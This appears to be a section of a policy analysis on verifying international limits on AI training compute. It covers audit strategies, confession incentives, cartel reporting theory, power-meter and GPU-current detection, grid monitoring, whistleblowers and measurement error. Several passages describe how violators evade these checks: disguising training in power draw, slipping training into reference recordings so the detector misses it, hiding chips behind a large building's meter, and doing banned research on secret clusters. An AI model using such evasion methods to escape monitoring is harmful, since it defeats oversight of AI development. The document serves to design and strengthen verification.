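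Auditors need to know which way people are tempted to lie. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers people who gain by overstating their ability. It proposes never auditing claims below a certain level and, above that level, auditing higher claims more often. Under a compute limit, developers are tempted to understate how much they used, so inspectors should concentrate on low figures.

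If inspectors looked hardest at compute reports just below the limit, a violator would report a lower figure. Estornell and colleagues prove that when a decision depends on a threshold, the best policy is to audit with equal probability everyone who could have gained by lying. Inspectors can skip anyone whose report must be true and should always audit a report that must be false.

Other records can therefore make audits more effective. Suppose 20 companies report figures below the limit and inspectors can audit two of them, so a is 0.1. If chip sales records show that ten of the companies own too few chips to have passed the limit, inspectors can audit only the other ten, for which a rises to 0.2. With the running payoffs, the penalty needed to deter cheating then falls from 12.1 to 6.0 with no extra audits.

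Das and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that once a regulator announces its audit rates, the people it oversees settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the regulator. The regulator must therefore avoid leaving anyone indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In their model a larger penalty never hurts the regulator. Because the regulator has committed to its audit rates, Tsebelis's paradox does not arise. They also find that, under certain assumptions, a regulator gains nothing by adjusting its audits after seeing the overall pattern of reports. This result relies on a population so large that no single report affects the pattern, which isn't true of two rival states.

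The cost of audits may also affect how strict the limit should be. In Jaag (2026), *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, a regulator relies on private reports backed by random audits. The more of a risky activity it permits, the more it must spend on audits to deter false reports. Higher audit costs therefore favour discouraging the activity itself more strongly. Jaag's regulator can legally commit to the audits and can collect the fines, but two sovereign rivals would have to create both powers by agreement.

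### Paying violators to confess

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that an enforcer can save money by offering a lower fine to violators who report themselves. With p at 0.06 and a penalty of 12.1, a violator who stays silent can expect to lose 0.72, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly lower. This deters violations almost as well as before, but the enforcer no longer has to investigate those who confess, and they no longer risk a ruinous penalty. However, violators have a reason to confess only if the enforcer can still impose the full 12.1 on those who stay silent.

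A small charge for correcting self-reported compute could work well for a regulator and a company. The company might discover after training that it had undercounted, and keeping the charge small would encourage it to come forward.

When a state confesses a violation, it can lose more than the fine because its rival also learns of the violation. If the rival responds by racing, the violator's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. Staying silent yields 3.2 − 0.72 = 2.48 on average, so the violator would confess only if it received about 1.5 in compensation. Reduced penalties are therefore more promising for accidental or minor breaches, which the rival could forgive.

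### How unverified reports can help

Unverifiable reports may still support an agreement if the two sides can compare them. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna proved this for cartels in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016). In their model, each firm knows its own prices and sales but never sees its rival's. Under certain conditions, firms that exchange unverified sales reports can collude almost perfectly, which they cannot do without communicating.

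The comparison works because firms that charge similar prices have sales that rise and fall together. If one firm secretly cuts its price, its sales become a worse guide to its rival's, so it can't reliably make a false report match the one its rival is about to send.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each receive a private signal that is high or low with equal probability. While both comply, the signals match 90 percent of the time. If A cheats, its signal no longer helps predict B's, so any report A sends matches B's only half the time. A mismatch then serves as an alarm, with p = 0.50 when A cheats and q = 0.10 when both comply, even though nobody verifies the reports. A penalty of 1.75 would be enough to deter cheating, compared with 12.1 under the audits. A compliant country has no reason to lie, because telling the truth gives it the best chance of a match.

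A known total can also deter false reports. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) explains why firms might report their sales truthfully to a cartel that will make them pay for selling too much. If everybody knows the size of the market, a false report makes the reported sales add up to the wrong total. The other firms cannot tell who lied, but they can punish everyone, and sufficiently patient firms will then tell the truth. When nobody knows the total, truthful reporting can still be an equilibrium as long as demand does not vary too much.

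Evidence from real cartels gives this theory mixed support. Members of a carbonless paper cartel exchanged sales figures that later evidence confirmed. But in the lysine cartel, Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors and told staff in an internal memo to "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." The lysine cartel still worked for several years, so an agreement can survive some false reporting.

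Reports can be useful even if the true figures come out later. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) shows that early reports can let firms correct an unexpected shift in market shares before it leads to a price war. Two countries could similarly use early compute reports to settle a small imbalance if they expected a model's release to reveal the true figures eventually.

None of this transfers directly to training compute. One country's training run reveals little about the size of its rival's, so comparing the two reports would not expose a lie. The agreement needs another source of information that depends on the reporter's true compute and that the reporter can neither predict nor control.

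### Chip records, power meters and whistleblowers

Plan A, one of the proposals that prompted Gan's model, would have inspectors count chips and audit data centres to check each side's declared compute. A known total of manufactured chips could serve the same purpose as the known market size, but inspectors could identify who was responsible for a shortfall only if sellers had also recorded who bought the chips.

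According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rent out computing power already record the types of chips a customer uses, how many hours they run and how they are connected. A cloud provider could use these records to warn a regulator that a customer was approaching a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The records are most convincing when the developer and the provider are separate companies, because a developer with its own data centres would be supplying both the report and the evidence for it.

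Power use is harder to fake than a self-report. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. The chips in a large training run alternate between computing together and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

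If an agreement relied on one such daily test, with d = 0.87 and f = 0.001, a penalty of only 0.81 would deter a country from training at that site. The disguise also reduces the gain from cheating, because in small-scale tests disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to bring a model to the same standard.

However, if each day counts as a separate test, an honest data centre has a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A power alarm would therefore be a better reason to audit than to start a race. The meter also detects training but does not measure how many operations it involved, and the results come from simulated data centres.

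Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current of one real chip. The test first records the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, then looks for anything different. It found all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour unless inspectors combined the readings.

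The experiment also shows how a dishonest operator can corrupt the check on its own report. The test needs reference recordings of permitted work, which the inspector makes while the operator runs the chip. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of reference recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to make one kind of hidden training undetectable. The test did not flag the change and still recognised ordinary training, so an inspector who tried it on a known example would have thought it was working. In the model's terms, d had fallen to zero while the inspector still believed it was close to 1.

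Neither test can find training at a site with no meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether the electricity grid could reveal such a site. A hidden group of 16 H100 chips would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households use. The group would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity it sent out with what its customers' meters recorded, and reduced cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

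A violator could instead put the chips behind the meter of a large factory or office building. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings that might contain the chips. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need roughly as many visits as its workplace safety inspectors already make, about 30,000 a year. This seems feasible for a government that wants to find hidden chips on its own territory, but a rival state would have to let foreign inspectors make those visits. Parshall also does not consider sites that generate their own power.

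Whistleblowers could reveal hidden sites and false figures. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, a violation known to 20 people would have an 18 percent chance of exposure, and one known to 100 people would have a 63 percent chance. As Baker and colleagues point out, a government could reduce these odds by keeping the group small and choosing loyal staff.

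Several weak sources of evidence can combine into a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that chip records, power data and whistleblowers each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and a 2 percent chance of producing a false accusation. Together they expose 66 percent of violations and produce a false accusation 6 percent of the time, so a penalty of 1.2 is enough. This calculation is more plausible for a company under a regulator than for a state under a treaty, because a government that owns the chip factory, runs the grid and can imprison whistleblowers might suppress all three sources at once.

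### Honest errors near the limit

The EU's guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30 percent, so an inaccurate figure isn't necessarily a lie. An auditor who found that a company's true total was slightly above the threshold would not know whether the company had cheated.

The auditor's own estimate may also be wrong. Suppose its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true total, and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how often an audit would lead to an accusation if the auditor acted on any estimate above the limit, and if it acted only on estimates at least 15 percent above it.

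| True training compute | Accused if the estimate is above the limit | Accused if it is at least 15% above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10²⁵ (compliant) | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 68% | 17% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 95% | 66% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The 15 percent margin protects honest developers and requires only a modestly higher penalty. With 10 percent audits and the running payoffs, it raises the penalty needed to deter a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 8.5 to 10.6, but reduces the average loss to a developer at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 0.11 to 0.003.

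Developers would soon learn that small excesses usually go unpunished, so the effective limit would be somewhat higher than the official one. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the official limit lower. They could also make the penalty grow with the size of the excess, so that an honest error just above the limit would bring only a small penalty.

### Accurate figures that miss the violation

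A country can also break an agreement without misreporting its compute. Suppose the agreement restricts both the size of training runs and research into more efficient training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do the forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run at a monitored site. If the research halved the compute needed, a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, would achieve as much as a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP did before.

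An audit of the reported figure would confirm it, so the audit is no more likely to lead to an accusation against this developer than against an honest one. Therefore d equals f, and no penalty deters the developer even if inspectors audit every report.

Inspectors would have to examine how the developer trained the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that they review training runs for new methods and check the training data against the rules. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer trained on, but these are not ready for use. Reviewing training runs could also let a rival copy the methods it was meant to check for.

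Better audits of compute may lead violators to cheat through secret research on training methods instead of through oversized training runs. The audits would restrain a determined violator only if that research added too little to a capped training run to be worth hiding.
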